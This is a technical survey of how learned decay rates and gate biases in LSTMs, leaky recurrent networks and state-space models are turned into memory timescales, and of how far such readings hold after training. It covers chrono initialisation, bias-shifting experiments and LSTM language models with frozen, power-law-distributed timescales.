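# Reading learned decay rates and gate biases as timescales in recurrent and state-space models

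## How a decay parameter is turned into a timescale

Recurrent neural networks process a sequence one element at a time and carry a fixed-size set of numbers, the state, from each step to the next. In a purely recurrent network, anything kept from earlier words, pixels or sensor readings has to be stored in that state. At every step the network multiplies the old state by learned factors, usually below 1, and adds something computed from the new input, so older content shrinks as newer content arrives. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a design from 1997, work this way, as do state-space models, a more recent alternative to the Transformer, the attention-based architecture behind most language models. *DASC* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 model and the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3 among the openly released models that interleave recurrent layers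 of this general type with ordinary attention.

The decay factors follow from explicit numbers in the trained model, so they can be converted into durations. A factor of 0.99 per step suggests a memory of about a hundred steps, and a factor of 0.5 suggests a memory of one or two. Researchers in machine learning and computational neuroscience often make this conversion and then describe parts of the state as short-term or long-term memory. The conversion takes only a few lines of algebra, but it is less clear how much we can learn from it about a trained network.

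### Exponential decay and the free-input assumption

Take a single number h in the state, which the network updates at each step t by

h_t = f · h_(t−1) + u_t

Here u_t is whatever the current step adds, and f is the retention factor, the fraction of the old content that survives one step. A number of this kind, or a small block of numbers that evolves independently of the rest, is a channel. In LSTMs and older networks the usual word is unit. Now suppose that nothing more arrives after some step s. Each further step only multiplies by f, so after k steps

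h_(s+k) = f^k · h_s = e^(k · ln f) · h_s

Since f lies between 0 and 1, ln f is negative and the content decays exponentially. It falls to 1/e of its starting value, about 37%, when k · ln f equals −1. That number of steps is the timescale:

T = −1 / ln f

The half-life, after which half the content is left, is about 0.69 T. With f = 0.9, the timescale is 9.5 steps and the half-life is 6.6. The 1/e threshold is a convention, and choosing another multiplies every channel's timescale by the same factor. Yu and colleagues, for example, count the steps until only 0.1% remains and call the result a retention horizon, which is about 6.9 T. A channel with f = 0.99 therefore has a half-life of 69 steps, a timescale of 99.5 and a horizon of 687, so it helps to check which measure a paper reports before comparing its figures with another paper's.

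The application to gated networks goes back to Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Warp Time?*. They asked what a recurrent network needs to handle the same data played faster or slower, and multiplied the network's continuous-time equation by a speed α. In discrete time, α is the fraction of the state that the network replaces at each step, and 1/α is its "characteristic forgetting time". If the speed of the data varies, α must vary too, so it becomes a gate g(t) computed from the input, with 1/g(t) as a local forgetting time. A footnote gives the conditions for the fixed-α case, which are that inputs stop after a certain moment and that the bias and recurrent weights are zero. Later papers call this the "free input" regime.

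No network running on real data meets these conditions, but some of them matter less than others. Ohno and Kumagai (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Learning Long-term Temporal Dependencies*, asked how much a small change to the state at step s still affects the state at step t, rather than how fast the state shrinks. In a simple leaky unit without recurrent weights, the change is scaled by exactly (1 − α)^(t−s), whether or not inputs continue, because later inputs add to the state without altering how fast the older content fades. In a gated unit, the change is scaled by the product of all the gate values in between, so continuing inputs do matter because they change those values.

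Recurrent weights are a bigger obstacle. For a leaky network, *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) gives the effect of a small change in the state after one step as (1 − α)I + αDW, where I is the identity matrix, W is the recurrent weight matrix and D contains the local slopes of the nonlinearity. The formula for T uses only the (1 − α) part. Consider one unit with α = 0.5 that feeds back to itself with weight 0.9, where the slope is close to 1. Its leak alone implies a timescale of 1.4 steps. With the feedback included, the retention is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and the timescale is 19.5 steps.

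Ohno and Kumagai saw signs of such effects in trained networks. They measured how strongly the training loss depended on the input at each step, for an LSTM that received images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel (784 steps), and for an LSTM and a leaky network on motion-sensor recordings. At initialisation, this dependence shrank exponentially for inputs further in the past, as the theory predicts. After training it no longer did, which they attribute to the recurrent weights. Because the measurement pools the whole network, it cannot show which units had departed from the timescale implied by their leak or gate. Still, the results support the formula better for freshly initialised networks than for the trained networks that people want to interpret.

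### Where the retention factor sits in each model family

In a leaky unit the retention factor is a plain parameter:

h_t = (1 − 1/τ) · h_(t−1) + (1/τ) · tanh(U h_(t−1) + W x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input, U and W are weights, b is a bias and τ is the unit's time constant. In the computational neuroscience paper *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026), each of 100 units has its own learnable leak rate 1/τ, initially 0.02, or τ = 50. The exact formula gives T = 49.5 for that value. T is also about half a step less than τ for larger τ, so the two are interchangeable in practice unless τ is very small (at τ = 2, T is only 1.4).

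An LSTM computes the retention factor anew at each step:

c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · c̃_t, with f_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_(t−1) + b_f)

The cell state c is the part that carries the memory, h is the unit's output, c̃_t is the candidate new content and i_t, the input gate, scales it. The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The part of the network that produces f_t is the forget gate, a confusing name, since a high value means that the unit keeps its content. To get a single timescale per unit, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, apply the free-input assumption: no input, no feedback into the gate, no new content. That leaves f = σ(b_f), and so

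T = 1 / ln(1 + e^(−b_f))

| Forget-gate bias | Retention factor | Timescale (steps) | Half-life (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| 4.6 (more exactly 4.595) | 0.99 | 99.5 | 69 |

For positive biases, T is very nearly e^(b_f) + 0.5, so each extra unit of bias multiplies the timescale by almost e. Inverting the formula gives the bias for a desired timescale, b_f = −ln(e^(1/T) − 1). Chrono initialisation, Tallec and Ollivier's method of spreading gate biases over a chosen range of timescales before training, uses nearly the same conversion. Because the curve is steep, the timescale is also sensitive to the other terms in the gate. If the input and feedback terms shift the sum inside the sigmoid by up to 1 in either direction on particular words, a unit with a nominal timescale of 99.5 steps has a momentary timescale anywhere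 from 37 to 270 steps. Tallec and Ollivier expected gate values to centre on the value set by the bias only when inputs and hidden states centre on zero.

State-space models start from a differential equation and convert it to discrete steps. In the diagonal kind, which Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models*, worked out in detail, each component of the state follows its own equation:

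h_t = exp(ΔA_n) · h_(t−1) + B_n · x_t

In these state-space models, the learned step size Δ sets how much continuous time passes per element of the sequence. Each eigenvalue A_n defines a mode, a component that evolves independently of the others. A_n is generally complex, and its real part sets the mode's decay while its imaginary part makes it oscillate. The retention factor per step is exp(Δ · Re A_n), which gives a timescale of T = −1 / (Δ · Re A_n) steps. Gu and colleagues recommend a default real part of −1/2, and their sample code draws Δ between 0.001 and 0.1, so the starting timescales range from 20 to 2,000 steps. The timescale depends on Δ, A_n and the conversion rule, since some versions of these models replace the exponential with a bilinear approximation.

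Papers on these models often call Δ itself the "timescale", which can be misleading. The theory paper *How to Train Your HiPPO* (2022) describes Δ as controlling the length of dependencies, with a reach of about 1/Δ. A larger Δ therefore means faster forgetting, whereas a larger T means slower forgetting.

Mamba, the state-space model that Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, introduced, keeps A fixed after training but computes the step size from each token, the word or word fragment that the model is processing:

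h_t = exp(Δ_t A) · h_(t−1) + B_t · x_t, with Δ_t = softplus(w · x_t + b_Δ)

Softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is always positive. A large Δ_t erases the channel's content and lets in the current input, while a small Δ_t preserves the content and lets in almost none of the input. Humphries and Midgley (2026) explain in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* that the computation splits into independent scalar recurrences, each with retention exp(−λΔ_t), where λ is the magnitude of the corresponding entry of A. The timescale at any one token is therefore T = 1/(λΔ_t).

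The simplest case matches the LSTM exactly. If λ = 1 and z is the sum inside the softplus, the retention is exp(−softplus(z)) = σ(−z), so the bias b_Δ acts as a forget-gate bias with its sign reversed. Gu and Dao's default settings for real-valued models put the entries of A for each input feature at −1, −2, −3 and so on, and the bias-only step size between 0.001 and 0.1. The slowest channel of a feature therefore starts with a timescale between 10 and 1,000 tokens, and the tenth, if there is one, between 1 and 100. Channels of the same feature share Δ_t, so their timescales stay in fixed proportion as Δ_t changes. How far Δ_t departs from its bias-only value on real text has to be measured.

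Gated linear attention, used in several current language models, has the same form, but its state is a matrix. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, write its forget gate as a factor α_t, again computed from the input, that multiplies the old matrix before the new content is added.

### Four kinds of timescale

The word "timescale" covers at least four different quantities in this literature, and they call for different amounts of work.

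A parameter-implied timescale is computed from the trained weights alone. This is straightforward for a leaky unit or a diagonal state-space model. For a gated model, someone has to choose a value to replace the input, so the timescale also depends on a guess about typical data. Mahto and colleagues use zero. Yu and colleagues replace the input-dependent part of the gate with a fixed value, −0.3 in two of their models and 0.8 in the third. Using −0.3 gives longer horizons than zero would.

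A gate-measured timescale uses the retention factors that occur while the model processes real data. These vary from step to step, so they need averaging. Mahto and colleagues average the gate values and convert the average to T, while Yu and colleagues average the logarithms of the gate values before converting. For example, if a gate is 0.99 on nine tokens out of ten and 0.01 on the tenth, the average gate value is 0.892, which gives T = 8.8, but the average logarithm gives T = 2.1. If the gate values are independent from token to token, averaging them describes the mean fraction of content that survives, and averaging their logarithms describes the typical fraction over a long stretch. Neither average shows that this channel keeps almost all its content until a reset and then loses nearly all of it.

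An activation-measured timescale requires recordings of the channel's activity. The usual method, borrowed from neuroscience, is to measure how quickly the activity's correlation with itself falls as the delay increases. *Neural timescales from a computational perspective* (Zeraati, Levina and colleagues, 2024) reviews the variants. Some researchers fit an exponential curve, and others take the delay at which the correlation drops to 1/e or to one half. Different methods can give different timescales for the same data when the activity also oscillates. Short recordings tend to produce underestimates. Researchers can also change an early input and measure how long the change affects the channel's activity. Zeraati and colleagues stress that a timescale fitted to activity does not generally equal the time constant in the model's equations. They also note that in a nonlinear network, a time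 constant holds only near a particular state.

To test a timescale causally, the experimenter must overwrite the channel or switch it off (an ablation) and record over what distance the model's output changes. Zeraati and colleagues note that such control is hard to achieve in a living brain. In an artificial network, it requires little more than access to the code.

The timescale computed from a decay rate or gate bias may not match a channel's behavior or its effect on the model's output. The gate may rarely take the value that its bias alone would give it. A fast channel looks slow if its input changes slowly, and several fast channels can hold a value for a long time by feeding into one another. A slow channel may receive almost no useful information, or later layers may ignore it, so switching it off can have little or no effect even if its contents last a long time.

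### From a decay rate to a claim about memory

The difference matters most in interpretability, which tries to explain what the internal parts of a trained model do. Someone who calls a channel long-term memory is claiming that the model stores something there and uses it much later. A retention factor bears on only one requirement for this, that content in the channel would last if nothing interfered.

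A long timescale can even make a channel worse at storing single events. In the form of Mamba that Humphries and Midgley analyse, the weight on new input is 1 minus the retention factor, so a channel with a constant timescale of 1,000 tokens moves only 0.1% of the way towards its new target at each token. It behaves as a running average over roughly the last thousand tokens, and a name that occurs once barely changes it. To store that name, the channel would need a large step size at that token and small ones afterwards. This pattern depends on the text, so no single number computed from the weights can capture it.

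Weight values are thus indirect evidence about function, though they can be useful for other purposes. Yu and colleagues rank parts of the state by the horizon their parameters imply, to decide which parts a server should save between requests. They note that these profiles describe differences in storage, "not the importance of omitted units", and they tested separately how leaving out the short-horizon parts affects accuracy.

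## Chrono initialisation of LSTM gate biases

An LSTM's initial forget-gate biases set how long each unit would hold its content if the gates stayed at their starting values. The older practice was to give every unit the same bias, usually 1 or 2. Chrono initialisation instead picks a spread of timescales and gives each unit the bias that corresponds to its timescale. Later papers often rely on the argument behind this method when they treat a forget gate as a timescale, so the argument's assumptions matter.

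### From a change of speed to a gate

Tallec and Ollivier began by observing that inserting a fixed number of blanks between the characters of a text may make a task impossible for an ordinary recurrent network that could otherwise learn it. They call a class of models invariant to a change in timing if, for every model in the class, the class also contains one that responds to the retimed data as the first responds to the original data.

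At each step, an ordinary network computes new content from the input and the old state,

n_t = tanh(W_x x_t + W_h h_t + b)

and replaces its whole state with it, so that h_(t+1) = n_t. This is a one-step approximation to a differential equation:

dh/dt = n(t) − h(t)

Now play the data at speed α, where α = 0.1 means that a new character arrives only every ten steps. By the chain rule, the whole right-hand side picks up a factor α. Returning to discrete steps gives

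h_(t+1) = (1 − α) · h_t + α · n_t

This is a leaky network. An ordinary network therefore does not remain ordinary when the data is slowed down, but leaky networks with a learnable α can adjust to the change.

Real data may also speed up and slow down. In that case αt becomes an arbitrary increasing function c(t), and the same calculation goes through with the momentary speed, the derivative of c, in place of α. The network does not know this speed in advance and has to estimate it from the inputs so far. Tallec and Ollivier therefore put a learned function g_t in its place:

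h_(t+1) = (1 − g_t) · h_t + g_t · n_t

Here g_t acts as an input gate and 1 − g_t as a forget gate, so part of the LSTM design follows from requiring invariance to time warping. This invariance is only approximate, because a network of a given size can compute only some of the possible functions g. The discrete version also needs g_t to be no larger than about 1, so the argument covers data that have been stretched in time but not data that change too fast for the network's steps. Each unit can have its own g_t, which is useful if the data contain several timescales.

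Using the local forgetting time 1/g_t as a forecast also requires g to change little around step t. For example, a unit with g_t = 0.01 has a forgetting time of 100 steps, but if g rises to 0.9 five steps later, the unit loses 90% of its content at that step.

### Turning a range of timescales into biases

Suppose that the dependencies in the data span between T_min and T_max steps. The gate g should then take values between 1/T_max and 1/T_min. If the inputs and hidden states centre on zero, g centres on σ(b_g), and solving σ(b_g) = 1/T gives b_g = −ln(T − 1). In an LSTM, the forget gate plays the part of 1 − g and the input gate plays the part of g. This gives b_f = ln(T − 1) and b_i = −ln(T − 1). With the shortest forgetting time set to 2 steps, the recipe is

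b_f ~ log(U[1, T_max − 1]), b_i = −b_f

where U is the uniform distribution and the logarithm is natural. For T_max = 100, each unit draws a number between 1 and 99 and takes its logarithm:

| Number drawn | Forget bias | Input bias | Forget gate | Input gate | Forgetting time (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.20 | −2.20 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 50 | 3.91 | −3.91 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 51 |
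| 99 | 4.60 | −4.60 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 |

The forgetting time here is 1/(1 − f), which is about half a step longer than the timescale T = −1/ln f. Half of the units start with a forgetting time above 51 steps, and about 8% start below 10 steps, or roughly ten units in a layer of 128. The slowest units also let in just 1% of the new content at each step, because their input gate is 0.01.

A forget bias of 1 gives every unit a forgetting time of 3.7 steps, and a bias of 2 gives 8.4 steps. After 100 steps, a unit whose gate stays at σ(1) = 0.73 has kept about 2.5 × 10^−14 of its content, while the slowest chrono unit has kept 37%. Tallec and Ollivier use this to explain why biases of 1 or 2 do well on medium-term dependencies and fail on long ones.

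They call their formula "a loose prescription" and aim only for the right order of magnitude. They did not want to hold a gate near one value forever, because a rare event may call for an abrupt change of timescale, so they recommend the biases only as initial values that training can change.

### Effects on learning

The first experiments in Tallec and Ollivier's paper test the derivation rather than the bias formula. A network had to output the previous character of a random sequence, a trivial task unless the sequence is stretched by repeating characters. They compared ordinary, leaky and gated networks, each with 64 units, on sequences of 500 steps. When every character repeated the same number of times, the leaky and gated networks both reached zero loss. When the number of repeats varied at random, only the gated networks did. Ordinary networks performed worse than the others once the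 stretching became moderate. These results closely match the theory, which predicts that leaky networks fail when the speed varies.

The remaining experiments compare chrono initialisation with a forget bias of 1 or, in the last case, 2.

- **Copy task.** An LSTM with 128 units saw ten random characters, waited through about T filler characters and then had to reproduce the ten. With T_max set to 1.5 T, chrono networks did far better at both T = 500 and T = 2000, and they got past the loss that a network without memory can reach. In a version with a random waiting time, the two initialisations were level at T = 500 and chrono won clearly at T = 1000.
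- **Adding task.** The network read T random numbers and had to add the two that carried a mark. Chrono sped up learning at T = 200 and T = 750, and at 750 it converged seven times faster.
- **Handwritten digits, pixel by pixel.** There was no clear difference with the pixels in their normal order. With the pixels in a fixed scrambled order, which puts related pixels further apart, the best validation accuracy was 96.3% for chrono and 95.4% for the standard bias.
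- **Text.** On text8, a character-level Wikipedia dataset, chrono with T_max = 8 reached 1.37 bits per character and the standard bias 1.38. On the Penn Treebank, a word-level dataset, they used a ten-layer recurrent highway network with T_max = 11, so that the average bias came near the 2 of the original model. A single run gave results similar to the original. (The printed perplexity of 6.54 is far too low for this dataset and is probably a misprint.)

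The gains are large on tasks that require the network to remember something for hundreds of steps, and close to zero on text. Tallec and Ollivier guessed that short-term dependencies dominate when a network predicts the next character. The text experiments are also a weak test of long memory, since a T_max of 8 starts every unit with a forgetting time of at most eight characters.

Later work found the same pattern on harder tasks. *Long Expressive Memory for Sequence Modeling* (Rusch, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) proposed a new recurrent architecture and compared it with LSTMs with and without chrono initialisation. On EigenWorms, a dataset of worm movements, the network has to tell normal worms from four kinds of mutant after reading 17,984 time steps. Over five training runs, an LSTM with 32 units averaged 38.5% accuracy with the standard initialisation and 82.6% with chrono (standard deviations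 of 10.1 and 6.4 points). The test set has only 39 sequences, so these averages amount to about 15 and 32 correct answers, but the gap is still much larger than the variation between runs.

The same paper stretched the adding task to 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. The chrono LSTM did better than always predicting the average at all three lengths, while the standard LSTM never did. On a task in which a small image arrives in the first 32 steps and noise fills the rest of a 1,000-step sequence, the chrono LSTM reached 55.9% accuracy. The published result for the standard LSTM was 11.6%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. For heart-rate prediction from 4,000-step recordings, chrono initialisation cut the error from 9.93 to 3.31. The new architecture did better than the chrono LSTM on all of these tasks, so setting good starting biases is not the only way to give a network long memory.

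A simplified LSTM called JANET ("just another network") depends on chrono even more. van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018) introduced it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Forget Gate*, removing the LSTM's input and output gates and letting 1 − f control the new content. They explain why it needs chrono using images of handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, which contain runs of 10 to 20 blank pixels. With a forget bias of 1, a unit keeps at most 4.4% of its content after ten blanks. With the largest chrono bias for a 784-pixel image, it keeps 97% after twenty. JANET reached 99% accuracy on the digits in normal order and 92.5% on the scrambled version, against 98.5% and 91% for a standard LSTM. Because JANET changes the architecture as well as the biases, this comparison cannot isolate the effect of chrono.

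### The objection that chrono starts too many units slow

Gu, Gulcehre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that the chrono distribution favours long timescales too much. Drawing forgetting times uniformly between 2 and T_max puts most of them near the top of the range on a logarithmic scale. It also makes results sensitive to T_max, which Tallec and Ollivier set to values from 8 for text to 3,000 for the longest copy task.

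As an alternative that needs no T_max, Gu and colleagues draw the forget gate's value uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute the bias from it. Half of the biases are then negative, and the density of units with forgetting time x is proportional to 1/x². The shares below are calculated from the two formulas.

| Initialisation | Forgetting times at the start | Units above 10 steps | Units above 50 steps |
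|---|---|---|---|
| Forget bias 1 | 3.7 for every unit | none | none |
| Forget bias 2 | 8.4 for every unit | none | none |
| Chrono, T_max = 100 | evenly spread from 2 to 100 | 92% | 51% |
| Uniform gate values | mostly short, with a long tail | 10% | 2% |

They paired this with a second gate, the refine gate, which can push the forget gate further up or down. For example, it can raise a forget gate of 0.9 to an effective 0.99. A unit with a nominal forgetting time D can end up anywhere between about D/2 and D². In such a network, the forget-gate bias alone no longer gives even a nominal timescale.

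On a copy task with a 500-step wait, chrono initialisation solved the task completely, uniform gate values alone made slower progress, and a forget bias of 1 made none. On WikiText-103, a large collection of Wikipedia articles, uniform gate values gave the best (lowest) test perplexity at 34.9, compared with 35.8 for the standard bias and 36.4 for chrono with T_max based on the size of the network. Setting T_max by hand to 8 or 11 brought chrono to 36.1 and 35.8, no better than the standard bias. Gu and colleagues recommend chrono for tasks with long dependencies and sequences of nearly fixed length, or when there is time to tune T_max and the learning rate.

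A large share of slow units might also be expected to make the network unstable, but a recent theoretical result suggests otherwise. Fioratti, Marcaccioli and Casola (2026), in *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied untrained networks with random recurrent weights and no input. When the overall scale of these weights, the gain, is small, all activity dies out. Above a critical gain, activity becomes chaotic. For an LSTM their formula is

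g_c = [average over units of (i · o / (1 − f))²]^(−1/2)

where i, o and f are the input, output and forget gates at zero activity. Under chrono initialisation i equals 1 − f for every unit, so the two cancel. Only the output gate remains, and with an output-gate bias of zero the critical gain is 2, whether T_max is 10 or 10,000.

The cancellation comes from the second half of the recipe, b_i = −b_f. If every unit had a forget gate of 0.99 but an input gate of 0.5, the same formula would give a critical gain of 0.04, and ordinary random weights would make the network chaotic. Raising the forget biases without lowering the input biases therefore produces a very different network. The simulations that Fioratti and colleagues plot use zero or Gaussian biases, so the result for chrono initialisation relies on the formula rather than on those simulations. The result also applies only before training,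 and only without a bias on the new content.

Their analysis also shows that a network near the critical gain can hold information much longer than any of its biases imply, because the units keep feeding it back to one another. At the critical gain itself, some pattern of activity across the units stops decaying, although every unit's forget gate is below 1.

### Whether the initial spread survives training

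There is good evidence so far that a suitable range of starting timescales helps a network learn long dependencies. This evidence doesn't establish that a trained unit's bias reveals how long the unit remembers, because the experiments above compare the losses and accuracies of whole networks. A network could learn faster thanks to its starting biases and then store the information in a way that no longer matches them.

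Ohno and Kumagai, whose analysis allows for continuing inputs, found that the timescale reading fits untrained networks but not trained ones. They suggest that methods such as chrono initialisation probably work because the reading is valid at the start of training, when the biases have their effect. If so, chrono's success is not evidence that the reading still holds after training.

They also built a leaky network whose memory fades more slowly than exponentially. On the scrambled digits, it learned faster early in training and ended at 91.7% accuracy, against 90.7% for a normal leaky network. It did worse on the digits in normal order (92.4% against 94.6%), so slower forgetting at the start helps only when the task needs it.

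A trained bias might still be informative if training had moved it to a value that suits the task. On their copy task, Gu and colleagues averaged each unit's forget gate over time and over many sequences, before and after training. The chrono network's gates started close to 1 and their distribution barely changed, although individual units could have traded places within it. The spread probably survived because the sigmoid multiplies the gradient that reaches the bias by f(1 − f), which is 0.25 at f = 0.5 and 0.0099 at f = 0.99. This makes the gradient 25 times weaker for a slow unit than for a fast one, so the slow unit's bias may stay put whether or not the task needs it to be slow.

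The network with uniform gate values alone also kept roughly its initial distribution. With a refine gate added, which lets gradients through when the forget gate is near 0 or 1, the network moved from the same initial distribution to the much more extreme values that the copy task requires. The final timescales in these networks therefore depended on the gates' initial values and how easily those values could change, as well as on the task. A histogram of biases from a finished model does not separate these influences.

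*Anti-Collapse Dynamics and the Emergence of Multi-Time-Scale Learning in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2026) examines more generally when a spread of timescales can last. It defines each unit's effective timescale from the long-run rate at which gradient information fades, which depends mainly on the product of the unit's gate values. In the proposed model, training pulls unusually slow units back towards the typical range, while occasional large jumps move a few far outside it. If the jumps are strong enough, a broad spread persists, the network's sensitivity to past inputs falls as a power of the time lag, and the amount of data needed to learn a dependency grows polynomially with its length. Otherwise, the timescales cluster together, sensitivity falls exponentially, and the amount of data needed grows exponentially.

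The experiments used networks of 512 units on an artificial task whose targets depended on inputs between 8 and 640 steps back. When each unit had its own trainable gate, the timescales spread broadly, with large jumps among the slow units and an average drift back towards the middle. In a control, Livi froze the gates at their initial values and added noise with occasional large jumps to the weight updates of the slow units. The timescales stayed bunched together in all ten runs, as they did in ten runs without the noise, and both versions reached the same training loss. Large jumps alone are therefore not enough to spread the timescales, and the gates also have to be able to change during training.

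Livi's theory describes the late stage of training under any initialisation and does not deal directly with what happens to a chrono spread. Its long-run distribution depends on the pull and the jumps rather than on where the units began, so training would eventually replace a chrono spread with that distribution. The copy-task gates of Gu and colleagues hardly moved, but units with weak gradients may need far more training than they got. The theory also implies that a slow unit's timescale keeps changing between checkpoints, so a value read from the final weights describes only that checkpoint. Researchers who want a lasting spread can hold the biases fixed, as Mahto and colleagues did in language models.

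### Shifting the biases of a trained network

A more direct test is to change the biases after training and see how the network's behaviour changes. *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (Hirschi, 2026) does this to adapt a trained LSTM to a slower or faster version of the same process.

The starting point is a system that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its input at each step:

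z_t = a · z_(t−1) + (1 − a) · X_t

Running it γ times faster replaces a with a^γ. Hirschi proves that a single LSTM unit can imitate this system as closely as desired, with a forget gate of a and an input gate of 1 − a. To speed the unit up by γ, it is then enough to change two biases:

new b_f = logit(σ(b_f)^γ), new b_i = logit(1 − (1 − σ(b_i))^γ)

The forget bias is the logit (inverse sigmoid) of the forget gate value, and the input bias is its negative. In the T_max = 100 example, the slowest unit has a forget gate of 0.99 and forget and input biases of 4.60 and −4.60. Making it ten times faster gives a forget gate of 0.99^10 = 0.904 and biases of 2.25 and −2.25. Making it ten times slower gives a forget gate of 0.999 and biases of 6.90 and −6.90. For slow units, a tenfold change in speed therefore shifts each bias by about 2.3, in opposite directions.

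The proof sets the gates' input and recurrent weights to zero, so the gates are constant and the bias determines the timescale exactly. It also replaces two of the LSTM's nonlinear functions with linear ones. Hirschi presents the proof as motivation for the method, since nobody could derive the right shifts by hand for an LSTM trained on real data.

Hirschi tested the method in practice on the moisture of dead wood, which matters for predicting wildfires. Researchers class wood by how many hours it takes to complete about 63% of its response to a change in the weather. Weather stations supply plenty of measurements for 10-hour wood, but data for the 1-hour, 100-hour and 1,000-hour classes are scarce. Researchers usually assume that all four classes follow the same process at different speeds. Hirschi took an LSTM trained on 10-hour wood, used a grid search to find suitable bias changes for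 the other classes, and compared the predictions with field measurements made in Oklahoma in 1996 and 1997. The predictions were about as accurate as those of established methods that retrain much more of the network, although Hirschi changed only a small fraction of the parameters.

This is causal evidence that the gate biases of a trained LSTM help control how fast its output responds, and it is stronger evidence than any comparison of initialisations. However, the case is favorable because wood moisture behaves much like the simple system in the proof. The grid search also looked for changes that worked, so the result does not show that the formula would have predicted the right ones. The method also changes the speed of the whole recurrent layer. A network can slow down as expected when all its biases shift together, even if an individual unit's bias is a poor guide to what that unit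 stores and for how long.

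## LSTM language models with fixed forget-gate biases

Training may leave an LSTM's forget-gate biases near their starting values for reasons unrelated to the task, so biases from a finished model are hard to interpret. Mahto and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the biases themselves and freezing them before training, which gave each unit in the frozen layers an assigned timescale. They compared that timescale with the unit's gate values, how long its contents lasted, and how much switching it off harmed the model. Their work is the strongest case for reading a gate bias as a timescale.

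### How exponentials add up to a power law

Words in a text carry information about each other even when they are far apart. This is usually measured by mutual information, the amount by which knowing one word reduces uncertainty about another. Lin and Tegmark found that mutual information falls roughly as a power law, t^(−d), where t is the distance between the words and d is a constant. Mahto and colleagues reproduced this on two datasets, Penn Treebank (930,000 words of training text) and WikiText-2 (about 2 million). At long distances, a power law falls more slowly than any exponential. Under the free-input assumption, a single LSTM unit can only forget exponentially, but the average over a layer's many units can decay differently.

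Suppose that each unit draws its timescale T from a distribution P(T). After t steps, the average fraction of content left is

R(t) = ∫ P(T) · e^(−t/T) dT

To find a P(T) that makes this a power law, it helps to switch to decay rates, λ = 1/T. A standard identity writes a power law as a weighted sum of exponentials:

t^(−d) = (1/Γ(d)) · ∫ λ^(d−1) · e^(−λt) dλ

The integral runs over all positive λ, and Γ(d), the gamma function, is only a constant here. *DAMI* (2026) uses the same identity to set initial decay rates in gated linear attention. The weights λ^(d−1) add up to infinity, so they cannot serve as probabilities. Multiplying them by e^(−λ) solves this and gives λ a gamma distribution. Its reciprocal T then has an inverse gamma distribution,

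P(T) = T^(−α−1) · e^(−1/T) / Γ(α)

where the shape parameter α equals d and the scale parameter is 1. Putting this back into R(t) gives the same integral as before, with t + 1 in place of t, so

R(t) = (1 + t)^(−α)

The result is exactly 1 at t = 0 and very close to t^(−α) beyond the first few dozen words.

The derivation shows that inverse-gamma timescales are sufficient for power-law decay, but they aren't necessary. Livi shows that any distribution whose density falls as T^(−1−β) at long timescales produces a decay of t^(−β) at long delays. *Optimal Decay Spectra for Linear Recurrences* (2026) starts from similar facts about language but recommends geometric spacing, in which each timescale is a fixed multiple of the one before. It derives this spacing from the assumption that every doubling of the distance adds the same amount of predictive information.

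The exponent of R(t) also need not equal that of the mutual information, because R(t) describes how much content survives in the cells, while mutual information describes the text. For example, the mutual information between two weakly correlated Gaussian variables is proportional to the square of their correlation, so a memory that decayed in proportion to the correlation would need only half the exponent. In practice, Mahto and colleagues chose α by testing which value gave the best language model.

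### The learned distribution and the imposed one

Mahto and colleagues first examined a three-layer LSTM language model with trainable biases that Merity and colleagues had published in 2018. After training on Penn Treebank, more than 90% of its units had gate-measured timescales below 10 steps, and the longest were around 150. An inverse gamma distribution with shape 1.4 fitted these timescales well. As a control, Mahto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on text from a Markov process, in which mutual information falls exponentially with distance, and its timescales had a different distribution.

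This is some evidence that the statistics of the training text influence the timescales a network learns. However, the comparison covered only two families of distributions, so another heavy-tailed distribution might fit just as well. Other factors also influence these timescales. *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) measured how quickly the effect of past inputs fades in several trained networks. The LSTM's curve lay between an exponential and a power law, and the paper notes that its position depended on the experimental setup, including the initial forget-gate biases.

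The new model has the same architecture, with 1,150 units in each of the first two layers and 400 in the third. In layer 1, half of the units have T = 3 and half have T = 4, which requires forget biases of 0.92 and 1.25. The units in layer 2 take their timescales from an inverse gamma distribution with shape 0.56. Each input-gate bias is the negative of the forget-gate bias, as in chrono initialisation, but both stay fixed during training. The biases in layer 3 are trainable. The weights on the current word and the previous state are trainable in every layer, so a gate can still move away from the value set by its bias.

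Mahto and colleagues chose this arrangement by experiment. Layer 1 worked best with timescales between 1 and 5 steps, and assigning timescales to layer 3 made little difference. For layer 2 they tried several shape parameters, and 0.56 gave the best results on both datasets. This value implies a much slower layer than 1.4, the value that fitted the normally trained model. The following figures come from the formulas above.

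| Steps (t) | Average content left after t, shape 0.56 | Same, shape 1.4 | Units with T above t, shape 0.56 | Same, shape 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 3.5% | 30% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 7.5% | 0.16% | 8.5% | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 2.1% | 0.006% | 2.3% | 0.005% |

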